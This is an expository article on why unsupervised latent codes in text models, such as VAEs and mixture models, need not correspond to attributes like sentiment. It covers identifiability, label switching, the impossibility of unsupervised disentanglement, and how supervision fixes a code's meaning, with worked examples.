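# Why unsupervised latent codes in text models need not match attributes such as sentiment, and how supervision fixes their meaning

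## Text models with hidden codes

A generative model of text is a probability distribution over texts, from which a computer can draw new ones. Language models, the familiar kind, produce a text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from a distribution that depends on the tokens before it. Other models first draw a hidden variable, then draw a text that depends on it. Researchers call this variable a latent code, "latent" because the training data contain only the texts. A code can be discrete (one of a few numbered values) or continuous (a list of real numbers).

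Codes are appealing largely because they might correspond to attributes, which are properties of texts that people can name and judge. The standard example is sentiment, such as whether a review is positive or negative. Other examples are topic and tense. Training on raw text does not guarantee that a code will match any attribute.

### Drawing a code, then a text

Write $c$ for the code and $x$ for the text. The model has two ingredients. The prior, $p(c)$, gives the probability of each value of the code before there is any text. The likelihood, $p(x\mid c)$, gives the probability of each text once the code has a value. Generating means drawing $c$ from the prior and then $x$ from the likelihood. Since only $x$ is visible, its probability is a sum over every code that could have produced it:

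$$p(x)=\sum_c p(c)\,p(x\mid c)$$

For a continuous code, an integral replaces the sum. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, $p(c\mid x)=p(c)\,p(x\mid c)/p(x)$, which is the probability that a particular code $c$ generated a particular text $x$.

Fleuret (2025), in *The Free Transformer*, uses film reviews to motivate hidden codes. An ordinary language model trained on positive and negative reviews does not fix a review's sentiment before generating it. Each new word depends on what the earlier words imply about the sentiment. A model with a code could set the sentiment once, with a random yes-or-no value, and generate every word accordingly.

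Fleuret's toy example is a fair coin followed by a string of symbols, each of which copies the coin except for an occasional random flip. Suppose the flips happen 10% of the time. Given the coin, every symbol is 1 with probability 0.9 (heads) or 0.1 (tails), regardless of the earlier symbols. Without the coin, the probability that the next symbol is 1 depends on the history: 0.5 at the start, 0.82 after a single 1, and 0.89 after two. The description with the coin is much simpler, but both descriptions give the string 1, 1, 1 the same probability, 0.365, and they agree on every other string too. Nobody can tell from the strings alone whether the model that produced them used a coin.

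### A code with a handful of values

In a mixture model of text, the code is a number from 1 to $M$, and each value, called a component, has its own word probabilities. Nigam, McCallum and Mitchell explain the model with dice in *Semi-Supervised Text Classification Using EM*. One roll of a biased $M$-sided die chooses the component. That component has its own die, with one face for every word in the vocabulary, and each roll of it produces one word of the document, without regard to word order.

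A simple model might have a vocabulary of three words and two equally likely components. Component 1 gives "great" probability 0.5, "awful" 0.1 and "plot" 0.4. Component 2 gives "great" 0.1, "awful" 0.5 and "plot" 0.4. The text "great plot great" then has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1 under component 1 and 0.004 under component 2. Its overall probability is the average, 0.052, and by Bayes' rule the probability that component 1 produced it is 0.96. The word "plot" does not affect this 0.96, because both components use it equally often.

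Anyone looking at those word lists would call component 1 "positive", but the model contains only two columns of probabilities, with no such label. *Text Classification from Labeled and Unlabeled Documents using EM*, by Nigam, McCallum and colleagues, explicitly assumes that each component matches one of the classes people care about, and that words are independent given the component. The paper adds that real documents violate both assumptions. For instance, a document often mixes several topics, and grammar makes its words depend on one another.

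The usual way to fit a mixture is expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates two steps. The first uses the current word probabilities to compute how likely each component is to have produced each document. The second recomputes the word probabilities, dividing each document's word counts among the components in those proportions. Without labels, EM adjusts the parameters only to make the documents more probable, and it can stop at a local maximum.

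### The variational autoencoder

A handful of components is too coarse for much of what varies between sentences, so many text models use a continuous code and a neural network for the likelihood. The trouble is that the integral for $p(x)$ then has no workable formula, and neither does the posterior. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, got round this by training a second network to approximate the posterior. They called the combination a variational autoencoder, or VAE. (The VAE literature usually writes $z$ for the code.)

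A VAE has a prior, normally a standard bell curve in each coordinate of the code, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its decoder is the likelihood $p(x\mid c)$: it turns a code into a distribution over texts. Its encoder, $q(c\mid x)$, goes the other way and turns a text into a distribution over codes, usually a bell curve whose mean and spread the network computes from the text. Training raises the following quantity, averaged over the texts in the data:

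$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{q(c\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid c)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(c\mid x)\,\|\,p(c)\big)$$

The expectation on the left is the reconstruction term. It measures how probable the decoder makes the original text, on average, given a code drawn from the encoder's bell curve for that text. The term is high when the code carries information that helps the decoder recover the text.

The KL term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another and is zero only when the two are identical. Here it penalizes any difference between the encoder's output and the prior. If the encoder returns mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for a coordinate whatever the text, the penalty is zero and the coordinate carries no information. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.82 nats (units of natural logarithm), and reducing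 the standard deviation to 0.1 raises it to 2.3. Encoding information therefore improves the objective only if reconstruction improves by more than the penalty increases. The penalty also keeps the codes in the region that the prior covers, so that a code drawn from the prior has a chance of decoding into a plausible sentence.

Kingma and Welling show that the sum of these terms, $\mathcal{L}(x)$, equals $\log p(x)$ minus the divergence between the encoder's output and the model's true posterior. $\mathcal{L}(x)$ can therefore never exceed $\log p(x)$, and raising it makes the observed texts more probable, the encoder more accurate, or both.

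Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, applied the VAE to sentences, using recurrent networks (which process a sentence word by word) as encoder and decoder. Their decoder also conditions on the preceding words, and it can predict the next word quite well from those. In straightforward implementations, nearly every training run ended with the encoder returning the prior for every sentence, so the divergence was zero and the code went unused. Even with countermeasures, the code did little on a standard newswire corpus. The VAE's loss on test sentences was 101, including a divergence of 2, against 100 for an ordinary recurrent language model (lower is better). The VAE did better than the language model only when the preceding words were hidden from both. Its loss was then 125, including a divergence of 15, against 135 for the language model.

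A synthetic experiment by Fleuret shows what a code stores when it has room. Each training string was a row of underscores with a block of eight identical letters at a random position and exclamation marks scattered at random. Fleuret varied how much information per token the code could carry without penalty. At 1/64 of a bit, the model behaved like an ordinary language model. At 1/8 of a bit, the code held the position of the block, and at one bit it also held the pattern of exclamation marks. At eight bits, it held the whole string, and generation broke down. A person might have wanted the code to hold the block's position. The exclamation marks were random noise, but the code held them too because knowing where they fall makes the string easier to reconstruct.

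Researchers now use these designs on more than toy data. Fleuret trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a latent code on a trillion tokens and saw gains on coding and mathematics tests. Kumbong, Khare and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Concept Modeling*, encode a text into several levels of discrete codes, from a few coarse ones to many fine ones. The prior is a large network that predicts each level from the coarser levels, and a decoder turns the complete set of codes into tokens. On one benchmark their generator beat the strongest competing diffusion model, which refines all the tokens of a text in parallel, and ran 21 times faster. In the title, "concept" means whatever information the coarse levels carry. The training loss measures how well the text can be reconstructed and how closely the stored codes match the encoder's output, so it does not require a coarse code to be a concept in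 the everyday sense.

### The hope, and what the objective leaves out

Bowman and colleagues hoped that a code for a whole sentence would capture its style, topic and broad syntax. A decade later, *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) similarly presents the VAE's sentence space as one where a compact vector could hold syntax and meaning, making the representation easier to interpret and control. In *Toward Controlled Generation of Text*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2017) set the strictest requirement, that each part of the code should "govern and *only* focus on one aspect" of the text. Changing the sentiment code from negative to positive should then turn a complaint about cold soup into praise for the soup, in the same tense and at about the same length.

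The formula for $\mathcal{L}(x)$, though, does not include sentiment or any other attribute. Fleuret writes that, if training succeeds, the encoder in the film-review example would take a review and "would implicitly classify it as positive or negative". That is a reasonable guess if the corpus divides cleanly into positive and negative reviews and in no other way. If it also divides into reviews of horror films and comedies, the single bit could encode genre instead.

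Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, address a related problem. They start from a language model that can solve a task by several strategies and try to add a code that selects among them. They observe that the standard objective fits the overall distribution of the responses and fits the encoder to the posterior of whichever arrangement of codes produced that distribution. This leaves an identifiability problem, because many arrangements produce nearly the same distribution and the observed text does not determine the code. The code may represent the strategy, the wording or something peculiar to each problem, or it may have no effect. Altabaa and Lafferty changed the objective to favour codes that explain what is hard for the original model to predict, and the resulting codes did line up with strategies. They still needed strategy labels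 to check this, but used them only for evaluation.

### Predicting, controlling and naming

The claim that a model "has a sentiment code" could mean several things, and evidence for one meaning is often weak evidence for the others.

A code predicts sentiment if knowing its value for a given text lets an observer guess, better than chance, whether the text is favourable. Researchers can test this by encoding labelled reviews and counting the correct guesses. A code controls sentiment if changing its value changes the sentiment of the generated text, and the control is clean if the rest of the content stays the same. Testing control requires an intervention, in which researchers set the code, generate text and read the result. People name the code when they decide that it stands for sentiment and that its high values mean "positive" rather than "negative".

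*On Variational Learning of Controllable Representations for Text without Supervision* (Xu, Cheung and Cao, 2020) describes a VAE, trained on restaurant reviews, in which one of the code's 80 dimensions predicted sentiment but did not give usable control over it. That dimension's value alone classified sentiment correctly about 75% of the time, while the others stayed near 50%. Shifting it slightly before decoding usually did not flip the sentiment. Pushing it to its extreme did, but the new sentence had little to do with the old one. For example, a complaint about a pizza without toppings became praise for the service and the food "in charlotte".

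The same gap appears inside large language models, where researchers look for directions in the activations (the numbers a network computes on its way to an output) and treat them much like codes. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) studied features that a sparse autoencoder, an unsupervised tool for splitting activations into parts, had extracted from Google's Gemma 2 models. One feature responded strongly to the word "primary". Amplifying it during generation did nothing useful, and at high strength the model repeated "school" over and over. Amplifying another feature reliably brought hair into the story, although the words that activated it most strongly were not about hair. Across the sampled features, those that scored high for detecting a pattern rarely scored high for producing it.

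Depth in the network accounts for part of this. Using prompts such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," Billa (2026) found in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* that a small trained network could recover the next word from the fifth of Gemma's 26 layers with 91% accuracy. Adding a direction for the desired word halfway up the model had no effect, but adding it near the top did. The information was present in the lower layers, but not yet in a form that the model's output step could use. In practice, as *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports, picking the features that correlate best with a behaviour is not the best way to find features that change it.

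Altabaa and Lafferty explain that control also requires a code value to mean the same thing from one text to the next. A value might change the strategy on every problem but select a different strategy each time. Each intervention would look successful on its own, but no name would fit the code because its meaning would vary between texts.

A feature's name matters most for interpreting a model, because other people read and rely on it. Researchers commonly name a feature after the texts that activate it, which are evidence of what the feature predicts. A reader who takes the name as an account of what drives the model's output is assuming, without a test, that the feature controls that output. Control can also come before interpretation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model with "known" concepts, which the developers supervise during training, and "unknown"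 ones, which emerge without supervision. Users can steer the output with either kind, so they can use an unknown concept before anybody has worked out what it is.

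## When several codes explain the same text equally well

Before anyone can name a code, training has to settle on one, and raw text may fit several equally well. Statisticians discuss this problem under the heading of identifiability. Write $\theta$ for all the adjustable numbers in a model. (In a text model with a discrete code, these are the probability of each value and the word probabilities that go with it.) Write $p_\theta$ for the distribution of texts that results. The parameters are identifiable if different settings always give different distributions:

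$$\theta\neq\theta'\;\Rightarrow\;p_\theta\neq p_{\theta'}$$

If this fails, two different hidden structures can lie behind exactly the same texts.

Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, point out that identifiability assumes exact knowledge of the data's distribution, as if from reading an unlimited number of texts. It still matters for finite samples, because no method can converge on parameters that even unlimited data would leave undetermined.

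No model with a discrete code strictly meets the definition, because renumbering the code's values changes $\theta$ without changing the probability of any text. Researchers therefore decide in advance which changes to ignore, and call the parameters identifiable if the data determine them up to those changes. They usually ignore renumbering for a discrete code, and for a continuous one they may ignore reordering the coordinates, flipping their signs, or even rotating the whole space.

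### How many words a mixture needs

Suppose half the reviews in a corpus contain the word "great". A mixture of two equally likely components can explain this if the word appears in 90% of one component's reviews and 10% of the other's. Splits of 60% and 40%, or 50% and 50%, explain it equally well, so we can't determine the split from the frequency of this word alone.

*Identifiability of Mixtures* gives a general rule for mixtures whose components are known but whose weights are not. The weights are identifiable exactly when the components are linearly independent, meaning that no component is a weighted sum of the others. A component that uses "great" half the time is the average of the 90% and 10% components, so the weights of these three are not identifiable. Teicher (1963), in *Identifiability of Finite Mixtures*, proved that finite mixtures of normal distributions (bell curves) are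 identifiable. Yakowitz (1969), in *A Consistent Estimator for the Identification of Finite Mixtures*, adds that Poisson mixtures are too, while binomial and uniform ones are not. The presence or absence of a word is the simplest binomial case.

Looking at several words together helps identify the components, but two words are not enough. Suppose the two components are still equally likely, each word appears in half of all reviews, and words are independent given the component. Word $j$ then appears with probability $\tfrac12+d_j$ in component 1 and $\tfrac12-d_j$ in component 2, and words 1 and 2 appear together in a fraction $\tfrac14+d_1d_2$ of reviews. If "great" and "loved" appear together in 41% of reviews, then $d_1d_2=0.16$. Both words could have $d=0.4$, which means they appear in 90% of reviews from one component and 10% from the other. But "great" could also have $d=0.32$ (82%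 and 18%) while "loved" has $d=0.5$ (100% and 0%).

A third word supplies two more products, and these are enough:

$$d_1^2=\frac{(d_1d_2)(d_1d_3)}{d_2d_3}$$

This fixes the size of $d_1$, and similar formulas fix the other two. The only change still possible is to reverse all three signs at once, which just swaps components 1 and 2.

Allman and colleagues prove a general version, using a theorem by Joseph Kruskal about three-way tables. A mixture of $r$ components over $p$ present-or-absent words is identifiable up to renumbering if

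$$p\geq 2\lceil\log_2 r\rceil+1$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Two components need three words, and four components need five. The result is "generic", which means that it can fail for some parameter values, but those values make up zero volume of the parameter space. The formula for $d_1^2$ shows one way to fail. If the third word is equally common in both components, then $d_3=0$ and the formula divides zero by zero. Allman and colleagues argue that this explains an old puzzle, which is that statisticians had used these mixtures successfully for decades while knowing that they were not strictly identifiable.

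The theorem applies to data that come from $r$ components with independent words. Reviews do not come from such a model, so the same code could represent either topic or sentiment.

### Four kinds of review

In a hypothetical corpus, every review has four words. The first two are either "novel, pages" or "film, scene", and the last two are either "great, loved" or "awful, boring". Each of the four combinations has a true probability of 1/4. The model's code has two equally likely values, and the model draws the four words independently given the code.

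The code could stand for topic. One value always produces "novel" and "pages", and the other always produces "film" and "scene". Since topic carries no information about opinion here, both values give "great" and "awful" probability 1/2 each, and likewise "loved" and "boring". The probability of "novel pages great loved" is then

$$\tfrac12\times1\times1\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=\tfrac18$$

with a natural logarithm of −2.08. The other three reviews also get 1/8.

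The code could equally stand for sentiment. It would then determine the last two words, the first two would be random, and every review would again have probability 1/8. Two codes are equivalent if they give the observed text the same probability. Topic and sentiment are equivalent here, so maximising the probability of the corpus does not favour either one.

Some groupings do worse. A "parity" code, which puts good books with bad films and bad books with good films, gives each review a probability of 1/16. A model with no useful code gives the same probability, because it treats all four words as coin flips. Within each parity group, "novel" is as common as "film" and "great" is as common as "awful", so the code does not help predict any single word.

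With a two-valued code, the average log probability of a review can't exceed log(1/8). Without a code, a review takes four bits to describe, one per word, where a bit is the information in one coin flip. Each bit of information about the topic or the sentiment saves two bits, because each attribute helps predict two words. But stating the code takes as many bits as the information it holds, which is at most one bit for a two-valued code. The largest net saving is therefore one bit, leaving three bits per review, which corresponds to a probability of 1/8.

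This does not contradict the theorem about mixtures, because the topic model and the sentiment model do have different distributions. Each assigns half its probability to reviews that never occur, such as "novel pages great boring" for the topic model and "novel scene great loved" for the sentiment model. Both assign the same probability to each of the four reviews that do occur, and training uses only those four.

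A code with four values would fit this corpus perfectly, with one value for each kind of review. To get a two-way sentiment code from it, one would have to merge the four values into two pairs. The three ways to do this give topic, sentiment and parity.

### When the decoder models the correlations itself

Neural decoders do not make the crude assumption that words are independent. Suppose that, given the code, the decoder can represent any distribution over whole reviews. With a topic code, the "book" value can give probability 1/2 to each of the two book reviews. Each review then gets 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, its true probability. The sentiment code also reaches 1/4. So does parity, because one of its values can produce "novel pages great loved" half the time and "film scene awful boring" the other half. A decoder that ignores the code can also produce each of the four reviews with probability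 1/4.

| Code | Words independent given the code | Decoder models whole reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 1/8 (log −2.08) | 1/4 (log −1.39) |
| Sentiment | 1/8 (log −2.08) | 1/4 (log −1.39) |
| Parity | 1/16 (log −2.77) | 1/4 (log −1.39) |
| No useful code | 1/16 (log −2.77) | 1/4 (log −1.39) |

The more flexible decoder fits the corpus better but constrains the code less. When the decoder generated words independently given the code, only a grouping that explained correlations such as the one between "great" and "loved" could fit well. The more flexible decoder can model these correlations without the code, so a good fit no longer depends on how the code groups the texts.

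The same holds for any corpus. Let $p^*(x)$ be the true distribution of texts, and let $q(c\mid x)$ be any rule at all for assigning codes to texts, including a random one. Define

$$p(c)=\sum_x p^*(x)\,q(c\mid x),\qquad p(x\mid c)=\frac{p^*(x)\,q(c\mid x)}{p(c)}$$

Summing $p(c)\,p(x\mid c)$ over the values of $c$ gives exactly $p^*(x)$, whatever rule assigns those values to texts. A code for whether a review has an even number of letters would therefore fit as well as a code for sentiment. If the model fixes the prior in advance, the rule must assign values in the proportions the prior requires, but an enormous number of rules still do so.

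In *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023) give a similar example for a variational autoencoder with a discrete code. The data come from two well-separated clusters, and the model has two clusters and a fully flexible decoder. One maximum-likelihood solution assigns the clusters correctly. Another has the same likelihood, but its two clusters are identical and each covers all of the data, so the cluster number carries no information.

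Wang and colleagues also prove that the posterior over codes equals the prior exactly when the likelihood of the data is the same for every value of the code. This is an idealised form of the problem Bowman and colleagues found, where the model didn't use its sentence codes. The proof also shows that the problem can arise without neural networks or approximate inference. Their proposed solution is to restrict the decoder so that different code values always produce different distributions. In the review example, this would rule out the solution with no useful code. It would still allow the code to represent topic, sentiment or parity, since the two values produce different reviews in all three cases, so it doesn't ensure that the code represents the attribute someone wants.

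### Swapping labels and regrouping texts

Suppose two training runs on the four-word reviews give codes that disagree. This may be label swapping, where both codes separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, but value 1 marks the favourable reviews in one run and the unfavourable reviews in the other. Or it may be regrouping, where one code separates reviews by sentiment and the other by topic, so no renumbering can make them match. Checking whether two given reviews share a value in each run can distinguish these cases. A favourable book review and a favourable film review share a value under the sentiment code, however its values are numbered, but not under the topic code.

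The $k$ values of a code can be numbered in $k!$ ways, which is 2 for two values and more than 3.6 million for ten. Any numbering works equally well for grouping texts, but a person who sets a code to 1 to get a favourable review needs to know which numbering the model uses.

Label swapping can also spoil Bayesian analyses, which often draw many plausible parameter settings and average them. Stephens (2000), in *Dealing with label switching in mixture models*, warns that the averages can be nonsensical, because component 1 in one draw may be component 2 in the next. Jasra, Holmes and Stephens (2005), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods and the Label Switching Problem*, illustrate this with measurements of 1,000 crabs that the biologist W. F. R. Weldon suspected of belonging to two subspecies. Because both numberings appeared among the draws, averaging gave the two components the same mean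 and every crab a probability of about 1/2 of belonging to either, which hid the clear evidence of two groups in the draws.

Stephens found that imposing an order on the components, such as always giving number 1 to the one with the smallest mean, does not fix the problem in general. When Jasra and colleagues tried this on a six-component model of the speeds of distant galaxies, two of the sorted components still had several peaks. This is partly because an ordering rule may suit one grouping and be useless for another. In the four-word reviews, numbering the values so that value 1 is more likely to produce "great" settles the numbering of the sentiment code. Under the topic code, both values produce "great" half the time, so the rule cannot order them, and it does not exclude that code.

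Grün and Leisch (2008), in *Dealing with label switching in mixture models under genuine multimodality*, call a posterior distribution over parameters genuinely multimodal if it has two peaks that no permutation of the components can turn into each other. Most relabelling methods assume that every peak is the same solution with its components renumbered, and Grün and Leisch warn that these methods may fail completely when that assumption is false. Their own method sorts the posterior draws into separate solutions and matches up the numbering at the same time, but someone still has to choose among the solutions.

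Ordinary review collections can also be grouped in more than one way. In *Which Clustering Do You Want?*, Dasgupta and Ng (2014) note that film reviews can be grouped by plot or sentiment, and a mixture of book and DVD reviews by product or sentiment.

### The same code every time, or the intended one

Researchers who cannot see the true codes often train a model several times and check whether the results agree. Agreement may mean that the model has found something real, but it does not show that the model has found the attribute they were looking for.

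Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, define the two properties separately. Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the code that a trained model assigns to $x$, and let $h$ be one of the harmless changes. A model is statistically identifiable, to within an error $\epsilon$, if any two best-fitting settings $\theta$ and $\theta'$ satisfy

$$\|f_\theta-h\circ f_{\theta'}\|\leq\epsilon$$

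for some $h$. This is an idealised form of run-to-run stability, since it assumes unlimited data and perfect training. Structural identifiability compares each solution with a hidden factor $u$ that helped to produce the data:

$$\|h\circ f_\theta-u\|\leq\epsilon$$

Stability requires the codes to match one another, and recovery requires them to match $u$, in both cases up to harmless changes. Recovery implies stability, because codes that all match $u$ must also match one another. But codes can be stable without recovering $u$. Nelson and colleagues give the example of fitting a straight line to a curved relationship, where every fit gives the same incorrect line.

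In the original review corpus, topic and sentiment are symmetric, so a run from a random start that reaches the maximum is as likely to find one as the other. If we add a third topic word to every review, and words are independent given the code, the topic code still gives each review a probability of 1/8, while the sentiment code's probability drops to 1/16. Every successful run then finds topic. The runs agree perfectly, but a researcher who wanted sentiment is worse off, because no successful run finds it anymore. The factor $u$ has to come from the researcher, because topic and sentiment are equally real features of these reviews.

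Disagreement between runs is therefore more informative than agreement, because at least one of the disagreeing runs must have failed to match the target. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments with more than 12,000 models of images. A lucky random start with poor settings could easily beat an unlucky start with the best ones, and the experiments revealed no way to tell good runs from bad without supervision.

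How stable a model looks also depends on which changes count as harmless. Nelson and colleagues compared two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model. After they matched the coordinates of one copy to those of the other, the average mismatch was 22% of the width of the representation space. Allowing any linear transformation reduced it to 13%. But a linear transformation can mix coordinates, so this agreement does not give any single coordinate a fixed meaning. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) examines the standard scores for recovery and concludes that each also builds in assumptions, including which changes are harmless, and that none is trustworthy in every setting.

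### Four ways to end up with the wrong code

A method trained without labels can miss sentiment for reasons unrelated to equivalent codes. *Analyzing the Errors of Unsupervised Learning* (Liang and Klein, 2008) separates four kinds of error in models meant to learn parts of speech and sentence structure from unlabelled sentences. The same four kinds apply to the reviews.

Optimisation error occurs when training stops short of the best fit. If both components start with identical word probabilities, expectation-maximisation never separates them, and the probability of each review stays at 1/16. Estimation error comes from a limited sample. A sample of 1,000 reviews might contain 510 about books and 530 favourable ones. Topic then fits slightly better, only because the sample happens to be split more evenly by topic than by sentiment.

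Identifiability error remains even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. It arises when several parameter settings share the top score and training returns one that is not the closest to the truth. The tie between topic and sentiment is an example. Liang and Klein give another, in which a simple chain of hidden states generated the sentences. A grammar can model these sentences with trees that always branch left or trees that always branch right. The trees are completely different, but both versions produce the same sentences with the same probabilities.

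Approximation error occurs when all the top-scoring settings are wrong. The reviews with a third topic word are an example if the goal is to recover sentiment, because the sentiment code now has a lower score. Liang and Klein demonstrated the effect by starting expectation-maximisation from parameters they had estimated from correctly labelled sentences. As training continued without the labels, the likelihood rose and the accuracy fell. For example, the part-of-speech model began to tag nouns that modify other nouns, as in "stock-index", consistently as adjectives. This made the tags more regular and the text more probable, but the tags matched the linguists' labels less well.

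The distinction matters because the errors have different remedies. Liang and Klein generated artificial sentences from a known part-of-speech model and tried to recover it without labels, starting from nearly uniform parameters. With 500,000 sentences, accuracy reached about 90%, and both estimation and optimisation error shrank considerably. Measuring accuracy still required labels, because Liang and Klein had to match the model's numbered states to named parts of speech before counting correct answers.

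## Why more unlabelled text does not settle the choice

Collecting more reviews reduces estimation error but does not break a tie between equivalent codes. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) that this holds for a broad class of models with several continuous codes. A representation is disentangled if changing one underlying factor of the data, such as sentiment, changes only one of its coordinates, and entangled if it changes several. Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition, but most start from this idea.

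### The argument and its premises

The proof assumes that training has access only to $p(x)$, the distribution of the texts. It also assumes that the prior treats the $d$ codes as independent, so that $p(c)=p(c_1)\,p(c_2)\cdots p(c_d)$, and that the decoder may be any function of the codes. If there are at least two codes, infinitely many invertible functions $f$ then have these properties:

$$f(c)\ \text{has the same distribution as}\ c,\qquad \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial c_j}\neq 0\ \text{ for all } i,j \text{ and almost all } c$$

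The condition on the derivatives means that each coordinate of the new code depends on every coordinate of the old one, so the two are completely entangled. If we replace $c$ by $\hat c=f(c)$ and have the decoder undo $f$ first, the prior is unchanged and every text has the same probability as before, so $c$ and $\hat c$ are equivalent codes.

A method that recovers $c$ perfectly would be wrong if the texts had come from $\hat c$. Even unlimited text would only improve the estimate of $p(x)$, which is the same in both cases. In their later commentary, Locatello and colleagues contrast this with learning from labels, where even a simple method that copies the labels of the most similar examples converges on the right answer as labelled examples accumulate.

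### Rotating two Gaussian codes

The simplest such $f$ is a rotation. Suppose $c_1$ stands for sentiment and $c_2$ for formality, and each has the standard bell curve (Gaussian) as its prior. Their joint density is

$$p(c_1,c_2)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(c_1^2+c_2^2)/2}$$

This depends only on the distance from the origin, so turning the whole plane leaves it unchanged. A turn of 45 degrees gives the new codes

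$$\hat c_1=\frac{c_1-c_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad \hat c_2=\frac{c_1+c_2}{\sqrt2}$$

A favourable review of average formality, at (1, 0), moves to about (0.71, 0.71). Both points lie at distance 1 from the origin and have density 0.097. Like the old codes, the new ones have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and are independent of each other.

However, $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ make poor controls. Raising $\hat c_1$ by 1 while holding $\hat c_2$ fixed raises sentiment by 0.71 and lowers formality by 0.71, so the review becomes more positive and more casual. Rotating the codes by any other angle also mixes the two attributes, except for multiples of 90 degrees, which only swap the codes or reverse their signs.

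Statisticians encountered this problem long ago in factor analysis, which explains measurements as weighted sums of hidden Gaussian factors. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) note in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that VAEs have the same problem because they use Gaussian priors.

The proof in Locatello and colleagues' appendix extends the rotation to independent codes with any distribution. It converts each code to its percentile and then to the matching value on a bell curve, rotates the results, and reverses the conversions. For two codes spread evenly between 0 and 1, the point (0.84, 0.50) becomes roughly (1, 0) on the bell curves. A 45-degree rotation takes it to (0.71, 0.71), and converting back gives (0.76, 0.76). The new codes are still independent and evenly spread, whereas rotating the original codes directly would have turned their square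 into a diamond and made them dependent.

With more than two codes, the appendix replaces the rotation with a reflection $A=I-2vv^{\top}$, where $v$ is a vector of length 1 whose first entry is $\sqrt\alpha$ and whose other entries are equal. Each $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.5 gives a different matrix with no zero entries, which produces the infinite family.

### The same trick with yes-or-no codes

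The theorem covers only codes that have a density, which excludes discrete ones, but a similar construction works when the codes are fair coin flips. In the corpus of four-word reviews, let $a=1$ mean "favourable" and $b=1$ mean "film". XOR gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match, so $a$ XOR $b$ is the parity code described earlier.

| Review | $a$ (sentiment) | $b$ (topic) | $a$ XOR $b$ |
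|---|---|---|---|
| novel pages awful boring | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| film scene awful boring | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| novel pages great loved | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| film scene great loved | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The pair ($a$, $a$ XOR $b$) takes each of its four values in a quarter of the reviews, as ($a$, $b$) does, so it also consists of two independent fair bits. The decoder loses no information, since it can recover the topic $b$ by taking the XOR of the pair's two bits.

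In this version the first bit, $a$, still predicts sentiment perfectly, but flipping it while holding $a$ XOR $b$ fixed also flips $b$, so praise for a film becomes a complaint about a book. Checking the code only by classifying reviews would not reveal this.

Yeredor (2010), in *Independent Component Analysis Over Galois Fields*, worked out when such mixtures are possible. If $u$ and $v$ are independent bits that both vary, $v$ and $u$ XOR $v$ are independent exactly when $u$ is fair, meaning equally likely to be 0 or 1. Suppose 60% of reviews are about films, regardless of sentiment. Then $a$ XOR $b$ equals 1 in 60% of the unfavourable reviews but only 40% of the favourable ones, so a prior that requires independence rules out the pair ($a$, $a$ XOR $b$). If half the reviews are favourable, the pair ($b$, $a$ XOR $b$) is still possible. Yeredor proved that the original bits are identifiable,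 up to their order, only if none of them is fair.

Uneven proportions are common in real corpora, but Yeredor's guarantee applies only to data that are XOR mixtures of the hidden bits. A decoder that can model whole reviews without using the codes still allows almost any assignment of codes to texts.

### A result from 1999

Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover independent hidden sources, here the latent codes, from mixtures of them. An example is separating the voices in a recording of several people talking. If the mixing is linear and at most one source is Gaussian, ICA can recover the sources up to order and scale. Nonlinear mixing removes that guarantee. *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1999) showed that the problem has infinitely many solutions if the mixing functions are unrestricted.

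Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the basic construction to the statistician Georges Darmois in the early 1950s. It starts with any two measurements of a review, such as average word length and average sentence length, and replaces sentence length with its percentile among reviews with the same word length. This percentile is independent of word length, because in every group a review is as likely to fall in the top tenth as in the bottom tenth. Word length and the percentile could therefore be taken for the two hidden sources. The construction could equally start from sentence length, or from any smooth mixture of the two. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this an "absurd case", because independence alone would let any observed variable count as a source.

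The 2019 theorem adds an explicit way to construct codes that are completely entangled with the original ones. It also made researchers who were training VAEs, hoping to disentangle their data, aware of the problem.

### How well the premises fit real models

The limits on what a real decoder can compute usually don't distinguish the original code from the rotated one. Neural networks ordinarily begin by multiplying their input by a matrix of adjustable weights, $W$. If $R$ is the rotation, replacing $W$ with $WR^{-1}$ cancels it exactly. This changes neither the network's size nor the sum of its squared weights, so a penalty on large weights does not favour either version.

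A tighter restriction on the decoder can exclude some entangled codes. Suppose the decoder has two bits and must score each word by adding separate contributions from the two. It can fit the four-word corpus perfectly if the bits are sentiment and topic, but not if they are $a$ and $a$ XOR $b$, because no weighted sum of those two bits separates "novel" from "film". The restriction excludes this pair only because every word in the corpus depends on just one of the attributes. In a corpus where some words were used for both good books and bad films, it could favour a different pair.

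Locatello and colleagues conclude that disentanglement needs inductive biases (built-in preferences for some solutions over others) that suit both the model and the data. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) proves that continuous codes are identifiable if the decoder acts locally like a rotation and at most one code is Gaussian. Such a theorem helps with text only if the process that produced the text meets the same conditions.

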